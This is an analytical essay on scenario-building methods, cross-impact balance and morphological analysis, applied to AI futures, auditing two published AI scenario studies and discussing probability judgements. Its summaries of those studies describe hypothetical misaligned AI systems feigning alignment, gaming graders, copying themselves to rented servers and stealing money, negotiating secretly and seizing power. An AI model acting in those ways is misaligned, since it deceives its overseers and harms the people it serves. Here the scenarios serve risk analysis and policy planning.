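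The world then cycles. The intense race makes developers cut safety spending, the low spending leads to an incident, the incident restrains the race and raises spending, and the race starts again once the incident is over. Weimer-Jehle calls such a loop a cyclic attractor. None of the eight combinations is consistent any longer, so a search for only consistent combinations would return nothing. The loop is still a believable future, in which people respond to each accident and then grow complacent.

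The one score that matters is easy to find among 12 but not among hundreds, so a team with hundreds of scores should have the software vary them and report which scenarios survive. The team should also look for loops before concluding that its variables allow no future.

### Why stability is the wrong filter for takeover

In the original example, the method discards the combination of an intense race, low spending and a serious incident because people respond to the incident. But a takeover would be most likely before they respond, when developers have little safety work to rely on, their systems are already causing serious harm, and nobody has slowed down yet. A report that presented only the stable scenario would leave out this dangerous period and describe only what comes after it.

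Stability is a better test for some other subjects. Lloyd and Schweizer (2013), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, defend its use because climate researchers want scenarios of long-term trends. A population trend has to last for decades to have much effect on the climate. An AI takeover might require people to be unprepared for only a few weeks, so it doesn't matter whether those conditions could have lasted for twenty years.

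One remedy is to relax the rule. Weimer-Jehle measures a combination's inconsistency by its largest gap, where a gap is how much more support an alternative has than the chosen value. In the dangerous combination, an intense race scores −1 and a restrained race +1, a gap of 2, and the gap for spending is also 2. This is the smallest inconsistency among the seven unstable combinations; the others range from 4 to 10. A team that tolerated a gap of 2 would therefore keep both the stable combination and the dangerous one. The dangerous combination survives partly by luck, because with different scores a dangerous moment could be very inconsistent and therefore very brief.

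Treating the whole path as the scenario, as Abdelwahed and colleagues do with their chains of events, is safer because it keeps the transitions in the result. A team using cross-impact balance can do much the same by writing up the four steps above as one story and asking at each step what could go wrong.

### Adding an event that nobody can undo

The example also assumes that people recover from a serious incident. The scores of −2 and −3 in that row mean that developers slow down and spend more on safety afterwards, and the incident then ends. After a takeover, people might no longer control the race or the budget.

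The simplest change is to let an event sustain itself. In an ordinary matrix no variable influences itself, but Weimer-Jehle also defines an extended matrix in which it can. Suppose that a serious incident gives itself +4, and "no incident" −4. With a restrained race and high spending, support for "no incident" after an incident is then

1 + 2 − 4 = −1

so the incident never ends. There are now two stable combinations, one with no incident and one with a permanent incident. If all the values under pressure change together, seven of the eight combinations end in the permanent incident, including the one that is already there. Only a world that begins with a restrained race, high spending and no incident stays safe. In the original model all eight ended in safety, so a single assumption about recovery reverses the result.

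The new stable state still describes a takeover poorly, because in it people restrain the race and pay for safety research after they have lost power. The incident variable needs three values: none, recoverable and takeover. Takeover would strongly support itself, and its effects on the race and on spending would depend on the AI systems' goals. The experts would also have to score which conditions turn a recoverable incident into a takeover, which is not covered in the original example.

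Alternatively, the team could write two tables of scores, one for a world that people control and one for a world that they don't. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, describes software that can switch between tables according to the current combination and the path that led to it. To make a takeover irreversible, the team would allow a switch to the second table but not back. Ross's example, about cutting carbon emissions, keeps each run's overall storyline fixed and does not use the switch.

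Neither change accounts for chance. At each step, the method selects the value with the most support, however small its lead. If the scores slightly favour recovery over takeover, it selects recovery every time, even when takeover has a real but modest chance. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) objects to versions of the method without probabilities on similar grounds. A risk assessment should, if anything, overstate the danger, and these versions do not guarantee that.

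Ross partly answers the objection by treating each score as uncertain. His program draws new scores at random around the experts' estimates, with a spread that widens in later periods, and adds random shocks. In one set of 500 runs, 14 (2.8 percent) ended with high emissions, an outcome that stayed at or near zero in the other sets. A takeover study could look for rare endings in the same way, but it should not present the share of runs that end in takeover as the probability of takeover, because that share depends on how much randomness the analyst adds. Ross describes the method as "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and warns against treating its paths as validated projections.

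### The comparison with intuitive scenarios in climate research

Lloyd and Schweizer compare cross-impact balance with intuitive scenario building, which usually takes the form of a two-by-two matrix. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used that approach for its 2000 emissions scenarios. One axis ran from globalisation to regionalism and the other from conventional economic development to sustainable development. The scenario writers decided as a group what population, economic growth and energy use would look like in each quadrant.

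Lloyd and Schweizer grant that this lets people imagine sudden breaks with the past. Besides the small number of futures that a matrix covers, they have three complaints about using it in scientific assessments:

- Other researchers cannot reproduce the stories, because the writers leave many of their assumptions unstated.
- The variables interact in too many ways for anybody to keep in mind at once.
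- Discussion in a group can silence people who know something inconvenient.

Their main example of the alternative is a study by Schweizer and O'Neill, which surveyed 25 experts to choose 13 social and economic variables, each with a low, medium or high trend. This gave 3¹³ = 1,594,323 combinations and required 1,404 scores. Researchers from different fields separately scored only the parts they knew about, and could give 108 scores in about an hour. Schweizer and O'Neill then examined the 1,000 most consistent combinations, without requiring perfect consistency.

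They found that the quality of government strongly influenced how hard it would be for societies to adapt to climate change. Earlier climate scenarios had treated government superficially, and most of the experts who supplied scores did not model it in their own work. Its importance emerged because people from several fields independently judged that it affected their own variable.

This is a good example of what the method can reveal, but it does not show that a workshop would have missed the same thing. Nobody gave a comparable group the same 13 variables and asked it to write scenarios. Schweizer also helped produce both the study and the comparison that praises it. Lloyd and Schweizer cite a review of 136 studies in which mechanical procedures nearly always predicted at least as well as human judgement. Those studies covered matters such as parole violations and psychiatric diagnoses,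 where researchers could check the predictions against what happened, which nobody can yet do for a scenario set in the late twenty-first century.

Their case about openness is much stronger. A critic who thinks that Schweizer and O'Neill overrated government can find the scores responsible, change them and run the calculation again, which a critic of the IPCC's four stories cannot do. This openness requires far more work from whoever organises the study, and Lloyd and Schweizer stress that the scores are useless if experts guess without thinking. They limit their argument to scientific assessments and make no claim about business planning.

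### Uses close to AI futures

The *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* at ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre where the method originated, lists energy, climate and sustainability as its typical fields. Ross and Ross used AI only to generate scores, by simulating energy experts.

*Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) is closer to AI in subject. It models the whole world in 2040 using 11 variables, including war, inequality, food and information technology. The variables have 45 possible values in total, which gives 4.05 million combinations. The team supplied more than 1,800 scores, and only 11 combinations were fully consistent. Nine describe similar futures of poverty, authoritarian rule and violence, one describes general collapse, and one describes strong democracy with a large improvement in human welfare.

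The model includes little detail about advanced AI. Its information technology variable has three possible values (limited, managed and unmanaged rollout), none of which specifies how capable AI systems are or what goals they pursue. An AI takeover and a badly regulated market for chatbots could both count as "unmanaged rollout". The three scenarios that attract the most starting combinations all include this value, but they don't show what unmanaged rollout would lead to if the technology were transformative.

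The count of 11 also overstates how many different futures the model produced. The second and third largest scenarios differ only in how much the climate warms. Since the other ten variables are the same in both, the two levels of warming can both be consistent only if those variables support them equally. A small change to the relevant scores would break the tie and remove one of the scenarios. The scores also differ in meaning between Homer-Dixon and colleagues, who use a larger number for greater confidence in an influence, and Weimer-Jehle, who uses it for a stronger influence. If a team adds up confidence, a weak influence that everybody is sure about can outweigh a strong one that they doubt.

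Homer-Dixon and colleagues call the stable scenarios "the world's most probable futures", partly because unstable combinations tend to move towards them. More than three million combinations lead to the nine bleak futures and only about ten thousand to the hopeful one. But these counts weight every starting combination equally, although the real world starts from only one. They also depend on how finely the team divided each variable. And the world may not reach a stable state by 2040, in which case people would spend the years until then in one of the combinations the method discarded.

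## Two published AI studies checked step by step

Two published morphological studies of advanced AI include enough working for a reader to repeat the calculations. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) starts with more than 15 million combinations and uses a survey and a clustering program to arrive at four futures. The Centre for Future Generations started with 512 combinations and arrived at ten endings, mostly by argument.

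### How Kilian and colleagues built their futures

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey worked at the National Intelligence University in the United States. They wanted to map the risks of advanced AI and its effects on international security. They published the study in the journal *Futures* in August 2023, nine months after the preprint.

Their box has 14 variables. Six describe the technology, including how capable AI becomes and how fast the transition is. Three describe competition and the main dangers. The other five cover control, including safety techniques, governance, and who develops the first advanced system. The work then went as follows:

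1. They asked AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online forums to rate each value for its likelihood and its impact on society and security. They received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many people found harder to judge.
2. They scored pairs of values by averaging the ratings of the two values in each pair. This gave 1,120 scored pairs.
3. They looked for values with correlated ratings and drew the connections as a network.
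4. They used a program to sort the scored pairs into four clusters, and wrote a future for each cluster.

| Future | How AI develops | Arrival of advanced AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slowly, with low capability, as countries turn inward | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Competitively, under a few giant companies | About 2042 to 2062 | Change that outpaces institutions |
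| Shadow Intelligent Networks | As a network of many interacting AI agents | About 2042 to 2062 | Misaligned goals in a system nobody directs |
| Emergence | Through a fast takeoff in Asia during an arms race | Before 2042 | System failures and power-seeking |

Respondents rated "20 to 40 years" as the most likely timeframe for the arrival of advanced AI, at 0.66, and rated "under 20 years" at only 0.42. They answered before the release of ChatGPT, and many would presumably answer differently today. The method matters more than these ratings because another team could repeat it with new ones.

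### Recounting the box

Four of the variables have four values each and the other ten have three, so the number of combinations is

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544

which matches the published figure. The number of values is (4 × 4) + (10 × 3) = 46. Kilian and colleagues state 47, but their own results table lists 46. This slip does no harm.

The number of pairs is a bigger puzzle. With 46 values, the box contains

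(46² − 154) ÷ 2 = 981

pairs of values from different variables, where 154 is the sum of the squared value counts. Kilian and colleagues report 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones, which is more than the box contained to begin with.

The appendix suggests an explanation. It describes three extra scenarios for superintelligence, and similar labels appear in the network results. Adding them as a fifteenth variable gives 49 values and

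(49² − 163) ÷ 2 = 1,119

pairs, one short of the reported number. If this is what happened, the cross-consistency assessment excluded essentially nothing. The only example that Kilian and colleagues give of an inconsistent pair is a value matched with itself, which fits that reading.

### Why an average cannot find an impossible pair

Kilian and colleagues asked respondents about each value separately and averaged the answers, so a pair's score contains no information about whether the two values could occur together.

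The published ratings and definitions are enough to test the scores on a few pairs:

| Pair | Likelihood ratings | Pair score | Could both hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability, slow transition | 0.27 and 0.33 | 0.30 | Yes, easily |
| Low capability, fast takeoff | 0.27 and 0.45 | 0.36 | No |
| AGI, competitive takeoff | 0.51 and 0.55 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Misuse as the main risk, goal alignment unsolved | 0.62 and 0.74 | 0.68 | No, as defined |

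Low capability means AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2022. A fast takeoff means it goes from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. These two values contradict each other, yet together they score higher than low capability paired with a slow transition, which describes an ordinary AI winter (a period of low investment and little progress). No pair can score below 0.27, the lowest rating that any single value received, so the scoring cannot rule out any pair as impossible.

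The last pair fails because of its definitions. Kilian and colleagues define misuse as a situation in which "alignment is under control" and people use AI for attacks. But the variable for technical safety risk has only three values, and each describes a serious unsolved alignment problem. Taken literally, this definition contradicts all three, which rules out a third of the box, or 5,038,848 combinations. An expert judging these pairs would probably have noticed within minutes, and the team could have added a value for alignment that works.

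The score for AGI with competitive takeoff has a different fault. If the ratings are probabilities, the two things cannot happen together more often than AGI happens at all, so the joint probability is at most 0.51. The average is 0.53. The error grows as a future gains more features. Emergence needs a fast takeoff (0.45), development confined to one laboratory or government programme (0.38) and arrival within 20 years (0.42). The average of these is 0.42, but if they were independent the probability of all three would be

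0.45 × 0.38 × 0.42 = 0.07

They probably support one another, which would raise the figure, but it could never exceed 0.38.

The ratings within a single variable also don't work as probabilities. The values of a variable should exclude one another, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. The ratings for the four transition values add up to 1.88, and those for the three timeline values add up to 1.51. Overlapping definitions explain part of this. The appendix defines "less than 20 years" as before 2040 and "20 to 40 years" as between 2035 and 2070, so a system that arrived in 2037 would count as both. Dividing each timeline rating by 1.51 to make them add up to 1 would lower the 66 percent that Kilian and colleagues report for "20 to 40 years" to 44 percent.

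### What the clusters group together

Kilian and colleagues sorted the scored pairs with k-means, a standard clustering method in which the analyst chooses the number of clusters, here four. The program places four centres among the data points and assigns each point to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

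In this study each point is a pair of values, and its position depends on the pair's impact and likelihood scores. Pairs with similar scores end up close together, whatever they describe. For example:

- Centralised development with system failures as the main risk scores 0.715 for impact and 0.56 for likelihood.
- Multipolar development with a fast takeoff scores 0.72 and 0.555.

These two points nearly coincide, so the program would almost certainly put them in the same cluster. But in one case a single laboratory or government programme has advanced AI, and in the other leading companies in several countries have it, so no future can contain both pairs. The clusters are bands of severity, and Kilian and colleagues describe them as running from the lowest scores to the highest.

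The network analysis has the same weakness. It found two communities of values, which Kilian and colleagues describe as a slower or more distributed future and a fast, centralised one. The communities also split almost perfectly by impact. Among values with a published impact rating, all those in the fast community scored at least 0.53, and all those in the slow community scored at most 0.56. The grouping may therefore mostly reflect which values respondents feared, rather than which values belong together.

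After the clustering, the team matched each value to one of the four groups and wrote the stories. Some stories combine values oddly. In Accelerating Change, safety standards and governance improve despite a tense international environment, and the main driver of progress is AI with a real or simulated body. Kilian and colleagues welcome such combinations as ones that other studies miss. They could be right, but nobody tested whether these combinations are consistent. Shadow Intelligent Networks doesn't fully match the study's own definitions. The story describes a low-capability network, but the appendix defines that kind of network as reaching human and superhuman ability in several fields.

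### The defence that the study was exploratory

Kilian and colleagues say they aimed only to outline the breadth of plausible futures, not to predict any particular path. They told respondents to judge each value on its own because they planned to study the interactions separately. They also acknowledge that some values are not mutually exclusive and that experts have a poor record of predicting AI.

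This is a fair answer to the complaint about sums above 1, since plausibility ratings don't have to behave like probabilities. But it doesn't adequately address the complaint about consistency, because exploring a set of futures means finding out which combinations could exist, and the later steps still used only the separate ratings. An exploratory aim is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the four futures "span the universe of plausible futures".

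The box is still worth using. Its 14 variables cover more of the subject than most AI studies do, and the appendix defines every value in at least one sentence. A group could judge all 981 pairs in about 16 hours, at a minute each, and then use fresh survey ratings to choose which of the remaining combinations to develop into full stories.

### The Centre for Future Generations' nine variables

The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025 and published them in July 2025. It wanted to help policymakers, especially in Europe, and chose variables that could change a major decision. It reports starting with 25 variables, although its published lists contain 22.

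To reduce them to nine, its staff removed variables that they thought worked mainly through others or followed from others. They dropped job losses, for example, because these depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Each of the remaining variables has two values, yes and no:

| Variable | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably carry out common office tasks of more than five steps |
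| Automated AI research | AI agents can make AI research and development at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method gives AI systems their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work |
| Narrow US lead | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
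| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anybody can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments run projects worth over $10 billion to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, make binding rules that restrict the most powerful models |

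Two people could apply most of these definitions and get the same answer, which is rare in scenario work. Their drawback is that a threefold acceleration of research counts the same as a hundredfold one.

### Recomputing the exclusions

Nine variables with two values each give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and published four exclusions with reasons. In the table below, the third column gives the type of reason for each exclusion, and the last column gives the number of combinations that would remain if a reader lifted only that exclusion.

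| Excluded combination | Reason | Kind | Total if lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated research, no scalable alignment | Alignment matters less when AI is less capable | Less relevant | 252 |
| Powerful open-weight models, no large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse matter more to policymakers | Less relevant | 280 |
| Escalating rivalry, no automated research | Governments would not race without very rapid gains | Implausible | 252 |
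| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no safety agreement | Both cannot be true while companies lead development | Inconsistent or implausible, depending on the definition | 240 |

The total is easy to compute because the exclusions affect separate groups of variables:

- With automated research, alignment and rivalry can take any of their four combinations. Without it, only one remains, in which alignment is solved and there is no escalating rivalry. That makes 5.
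- The front-runner, the US lead and the safety agreement have eight combinations, and the team excludes one. That makes 7.
- Open-weight models and guardrails have four combinations, and the team excludes one. That makes 3.
- Useful agents can be present or absent. That makes 2.

5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210

The published exclusions therefore remove 302 combinations and leave 210. Worlds without automated research shrink the most. They begin as half the box, 256 combinations, and end as

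1 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 42

or a fifth of what remains. All 42 count alignment as solved. Read literally, this means that people have learned to align AI systems too capable for them to judge in exactly those worlds where AI has not automated its own research. The result makes sense only if the alignment variable is irrelevant there and "solved" is a placeholder. In Plateau, the scenario in which progress stalls, AI systems still learn to trick the programs that grade them, so nobody has solved alignment. The label "not applicable" would have been clearer. As it stands, a reader who searched the 210 combinations for solved alignment would find 126, a third of them worlds in which the problem never became urgent.

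The difference between implausible and less relevant also matters to anyone who wants to reuse the box. Without the two exclusions based on relevance, 336 combinations would remain, so the team removed 126 combinations without arguing that any of them was unlikely. It says it left out a future with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely". Yet a minister considering a ban on such models needs to examine that future more than almost any other, because it is where the ban would sacrifice the most benefits and prevent the least harm.

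### Definitions that changed between pages

The code printed beside the open-weight exclusion does not match its explanation. The explanation removes worlds with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, that is, where guardrails work, while the code removes those where guardrails fail. Each version removes a quarter of the box, so the total is 210 either way, but they keep opposite sets of worlds with powerful open models. The team probably meant the explanation, because one of its published endings, Decentralised mayhem, is about criminals who use an open model for a wave of cyberattacks, and the printed code would exclude that kind of future. The definition of guardrails adds to the confusion because it covers closed models and biological design tools but, strictly, not the safeguards in an open model.

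The US lead has two opposite definitions. In the list of variables, a narrow lead means the top American developer is less than a year ahead of China's. In the explanation of the exclusion, the same variable means the United States is at least a year ahead.

With the definition in the list, the exclusion is nearly a matter of logic. An American front-runner would be a year ahead of everybody, including China, so the US lead could not be narrow. The exclusion would still remove one possible world, in which a Chinese developer leads by a year and no safety agreement exists. With the opposite definition, the exclusion removes every world in which a single American company is far ahead and governments have no agreement. That future is consistent and is one of the most widely discussed for AI.

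### What the published list leaves in

The four exclusions may not be the whole list. The Centre for Future Generations introduces the one about rivalry with "such as", and some strange combinations survive all four. In 84 of the 210 combinations, AI agents triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably do a five-step office task. A specialised research system might fit that description, though most analysts would want an explanation. In 48, the United States and China race for a decisive advantage while both belong to a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models, which could happen if both cheated.

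Excluding both of these would leave 102 combinations, still about ten times as many as the team developed into narratives. Whatever the full list of exclusions was, the team used judgement to narrow down the combinations that remained.

### Whether an excluded future has already happened

The published exclusions rule out the combination of having no method for scalable alignment and AI not having tripled the speed of its own development. That was the situation when the team wrote its scenarios and in mid-2025, when the stories begin. Even in Take-off, the fastest scenario, research does not reach three times its previous pace until 2027. The team called this combination less relevant rather than impossible, but every path into the future starts from it.

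The exclusion of escalating rivalry without automated research is more doubtful, because it rests on the team's judgement that this combination is unrealistic. The team argued that AI would probably not become a national security priority without exponential gains in research. But governments can race towards something because they expect it. The United States started the Manhattan Project years before anybody had built an atomic bomb. Arms race, a story in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, follows the same logic. The United States and China both start secret national AI projects in the second half of 2026, but AI agents don't dramatically speed up the American project until late 2027.

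It is harder to tell whether real events since 2025 have produced this pair. Spending above $10 billion would be easy to verify, but both governments must also be seeking a decisive strategic advantage, an aim they might hide or exaggerate for political effect. The speed of research inside AI companies is also difficult to measure from outside, and the definition is met if AI agents could accelerate research threefold, even if nobody uses them to do so. Because an outsider could easily be wrong about either half of the pair, a team that reuses the box should restore the 42 combinations that were removed only because of this exclusion.

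Open-weight models raise a similar problem. The world has powerful open-weight models as soon as a developer releases one above the threshold, but large-scale misuse would take time. The team defines such misuse as causing more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or a shift of more than 3 percent in election results. Until that happened, the world would be in the excluded combination, with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. This happens in Decentralised mayhem, where the safeguards on an open model hold for a while before a research collective breaks them.

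The team could reply, without contradiction, that its exclusions apply only to how each story ends. But policymakers have to act before then, and the best time to prevent misuse of an open model is before any serious misuse has happened.

### From 210 combinations to ten endings

The team grouped the surviving combinations into about ten narratives. It asked which broad situations policymakers most needed to see, then gave a variation its own narrative only if changing one more variable would alter the lesson. The Centre for Future Generations says it did not target a fixed number of scenarios but aimed for a maximum of ten.

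Exclusions cut the box from 512 combinations to 210, and ten narratives represent those 210, an average of 21 each. The published method does not match combinations to narratives. The main worked example describes automated research, a narrow American lead and no treaty, but the page has only "parameters = …" in place of the codes. A reader can therefore check the exclusions, but not the proportionally much larger cut from 210 combinations to ten narratives.

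Outside reviewers then changed the stories. The Centre says that it consulted 20 experts, although its list names 18, three of whom are its own senior fellows. It deliberately left out people who worked for AI companies. The review had a real effect. The first draft of Arms race assumed that competition would end in acute conflict, and reviewers argued that a long standoff was also possible, so the final version has both endings:

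| Scenario | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter: progress stalls and AI becomes a useful everyday tool | Decentralised mayhem: criminals exploit open models |
| Big AI | The agent economy: AI agents spread and open alternatives survive | Silicon blackmail: a few companies can defy governments |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia: a treaty allows licensed companies to build safe, advanced AI | Unstable pause: rivalry wears down an agreement to hold back new models |
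| Arms race | Hot war: China invades Taiwan and AI speeds up the fighting | Multipolar world: a nuclear standoff leads to a fragile truce |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution: AI runs a rich and mostly benevolent economy | Loss of control: misaligned systems seize power |

The two endings of Arms race differ in whether there is a war, which none of the nine variables records, so the endings are not simply combinations from the box. The reviewers added this distinction, which is a good reason to have reviewers but also a reason not to describe the ten endings as the output of a morphological analysis.

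In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) plot the five scenarios on two axes, the pace of AI progress and the concentration of development. They acknowledge that these dimensions "are not precisely defined" and that the positions are approximate. The diagram is a useful guide, but it doesn't show whether governments cooperate, which is the main difference between Diplomacy and Arms race. Both scenarios assume that the computing power used for training initially grows by a factor of 3.25 a year.

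The Centre considered adding likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it. That avoids the problems of the averaged ratings in the study by Kilian and colleagues, but it gives governments no guidance on how to divide their attention among ten endings.

### Where loss of control appears

Kilian and colleagues have no variable for whether people lose control of AI. The closest is power-seeking, one of the three values for technical safety risk. They define power-seeking as AI systems acquiring resources and hiding their aims, with a high potential for loss of control. Respondents rated it 0.84 for impact and 0.65 for likelihood. Power-seeking appears in Emergence, and Shadow Intelligent Networks raises a related danger from groups of AI agents that organise themselves. Because loss of control is only ever part of a future and never an outcome, a government could not use their box to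 learn which conditions turn power-seeking into a takeover and which ones stop it.

In the Centre's study, humans lose control of AI in one ending in ten. AI systems already run most organisations by 2030. In early 2032, small autonomous drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within a day, and their replacements all demand more robot factories. Most of the AI systems turn out to have been misaligned, each with its own goal. They negotiate in secret and build a successor that pursues a compromise among those goals. Humans survive in protected zones, and by 2196 only 220 million are left.

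This single ending represents a large part of the box. Automated research without scalable alignment, the most obvious setting for a takeover, occurs in 84 of the 210 surviving combinations. Those combinations differ in ways that could affect how a takeover happens, such as whether one developer is far ahead. Two of the variables the team dropped, a sudden jump to superintelligence and whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, matter especially here. The team thought a sudden jump would mostly raise the chance of misalignment. Leaving both variables out is reasonable for a general policy study, but a study of AI takeover would need to include them.

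The two endings of Take-off also share the same history up to early 2030. They differ mainly in whether the AI systems were as well aligned as they seemed, which training had settled years earlier. By the time the stories divide, no government decision would move the world from one ending to the other. The useful decisions come around 2027, when some researchers at the leading company suspect that its systems are only pretending to be aligned, and managers ignore the researchers.

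Loss of control also appears on a small scale in Diplomacy. An AI system called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before its developer and the authorities shut the copies down. The incident frightens governments into cooperating. Comparing this story with Take-off is useful for studying warnings, because in Take-off people have grounds for suspicion but no incident forces them to act.

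### A checklist for auditing a study

A reader can apply these checks to any published morphological study, usually in an afternoon:

1. **Recount the box.** Add up the values, multiply the counts, and compute the number of pairs. If the study reports more pairs than the box contains, find out where the others came from.
2. **Compare the definitions.** Look up each variable everywhere it appears. The values should exclude one another, and their meaning should stay the same from the first list to the final stories.
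3. **Test the scoring on an impossible pair.** Choose two values that plainly contradict each other and work out their score. If it looks ordinary, the scores do not measure consistency.
4. **Lift each exclusion in turn.** Record how many combinations come back, and whether the reason was that they were inconsistent, implausible or merely less relevant. Restore any that matter to your own question.
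5. **Look for the present day.** Today's world should be in the box after the exclusions, and so should each stage of the study's own stories.
6. **Trace the final selection.** Pick a few surviving combinations at random and try to name the scenario that covers each one. If you can't, the team's judgement chose the scenarios, and you should ask who took part and what they left out.
7. **Find the outcome you care about.** Check whether loss of control, for example, is a variable, a single value or only the end of one story. Then count how many of the surviving combinations could lead to it.

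## Probabilities, overconfidence and the evidence from experiments

After a team finishes its scenarios, it must decide whether to say how likely they are. Kilian and colleagues collected likelihood ratings, while the Centre for Future Generations left likelihoods out. Planners have argued about this choice for decades. Psychologists have run relevant experiments, but few of the experiments tested scenario planning itself.

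### The dispute over attaching probabilities

Opponents of assigning probabilities to scenarios object to false precision. If someone gives an AI takeover by 2040 a 15 percent chance, readers may treat the figure as a measurement, even though no record of past takeovers supports 15 percent over 5 or 30. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration, which is whether events given a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time.

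Probabilities may also narrow attention. A ministry told that one scenario has a 60 percent chance may plan for that one and forget the others. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against settling on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. *Scenarios for plausibility*, an essay in defence of scenario practice, cites the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options, which depended on the assumption that future turbulence would equal past turbulence. The essay argues that most problems of real interest are too interconnected to predict, and that scenarios are useful because they improve discussion of the choices people face today.

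When experts were preparing the IPCC's 2000 emissions scenarios, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider urged them to supply subjective probabilities, but they declined to express any preference among the scenarios. Schneider argued, as quoted in Morgan's *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections* (2015), that policy analysts need probabilities to judge how serious the implied damage is, and have to work them out themselves if the experts provide none.

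People do seem to weight scenarios without being asked. Shell's managers, given three, tended to treat the middle one as the forecast. Spending decisions also imply a probability. Suppose that a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $500 million of damage if a certain scenario came about. Judged by expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the scenario's probability is above

10 ÷ 500 = 0.02

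or 2 percent. A government that refuses to buy it on those grounds is acting as if the probability were lower, even if nobody ever wrote down a figure.

The same calculation removes much of the worry about false precision. The government doesn't have to choose between 5, 15 and 30 percent, because all three lead to the same decision. It only has to judge whether the probability is above 2 percent. A team can therefore state a rough range, and argue about exact figures only when the range includes the point where the decision would change.

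### Which descriptions can have a probability

Morgan adds that a scenario giving exact values for every year has a probability of zero, because it is a single line through a space of continuous possibilities. A range of values can have a probability above zero. For example, the forecast "AI systems match human researchers on 12 March 2031, when one company owns 61 percent of the computing power" is practically certain to be wrong, but it could well be right if the date were widened to "in the 2030s" and the share to "more than half".

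The combinations in a morphological box are usually ranges of this second kind. If the values of each variable exclude one another and cover every case, exactly one combination will come true, so the probabilities of all the combinations must add up to 100 percent. The story a team writes for a combination is only one example of how it might happen, so the team should assign any probability to the combination and tell readers that it does not apply to the story.

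### Why detail lowers probability

Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable, because every future that contains the detail was already among the futures that fitted the shorter description. The loss can be large. If a story has nine independent features, each with a 70 percent chance, the probability of the whole is

0.7⁹ = 0.04

or 4 percent. Someone who checked the features one at a time would find each of them likely and might come away thinking that the story was likely too. Averaging gives the same false impression, since the average of nine 70s is 70, which is the trouble with the averaged pair scores of Kilian and colleagues.

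The features of a good scenario are seldom independent, however. For two events A and B, the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose that a chip shortage and a slowdown in AI progress each have a 50 percent chance. The chance of both happening depends on how they are related. If the slowdown happens whenever there is a shortage, the chance of both is 0.5 × 1 = 50 percent. If they are unrelated, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent. If the shortage always prevents the slowdown, perhaps by forcing developers to find better algorithms, it is zero.

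Links of this kind can rescue a long story. If the first of the nine features has a 70 percent chance, and each later one has a 95 percent chance given those before it, the whole has a probability of

0.7 × 0.95⁸ = 0.46

Links between features can raise the probability of the whole scenario, but not above the 70 percent of a single feature. A critic who multiplies the separate probabilities may therefore be too harsh. The writer still has to explain why each step makes the next one likely.

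Unfortunately, those explanations also make a story convincing. The claim that AI systems will seize a country's power grid sounds far-fetched on its own. It sounds more reasonable if the systems do it to stop their operators from switching them off, even though this version excludes every seizure that happens for another reason.

### Tversky and Kahneman's experiments

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the fallacy its name. They published their main experiments on it in 1983, after testing more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems.

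One group consisted of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very high answers) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent, over three times as high, for the more demanding prediction of both events.

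*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay that applies the result to futurists, rejects the explanation that the forecasters took "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one of the two statements and had nothing to contrast it with.

A better defence of the forecasters is that the mention of Poland usefully reminded them of one way relations could collapse. People who had overlooked it might sensibly raise their estimate. Another question from the congress fits this idea. The forecasters gave a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22 percent on its own and 0.36 percent when it came with a dramatic price rise. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that this gap was smaller than in the Poland question because a large fall in consumption makes people think of high prices anyway. The two groups' answers are still inconsistent, but the experiment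 cannot show whether the detailed version made people overestimate or the short version made them underestimate. If the short version led to underestimates, scenarios could improve a forecast by revealing routes that people had missed.

That defence works less well for other experiments. In one, students chose one of several sequences to bet on, and won if it appeared somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never appear without the shorter one. Of the 125 students who played for a real prize of $25, 65 percent chose the longer sequence, apparently because its mix of colours looked more like the die.

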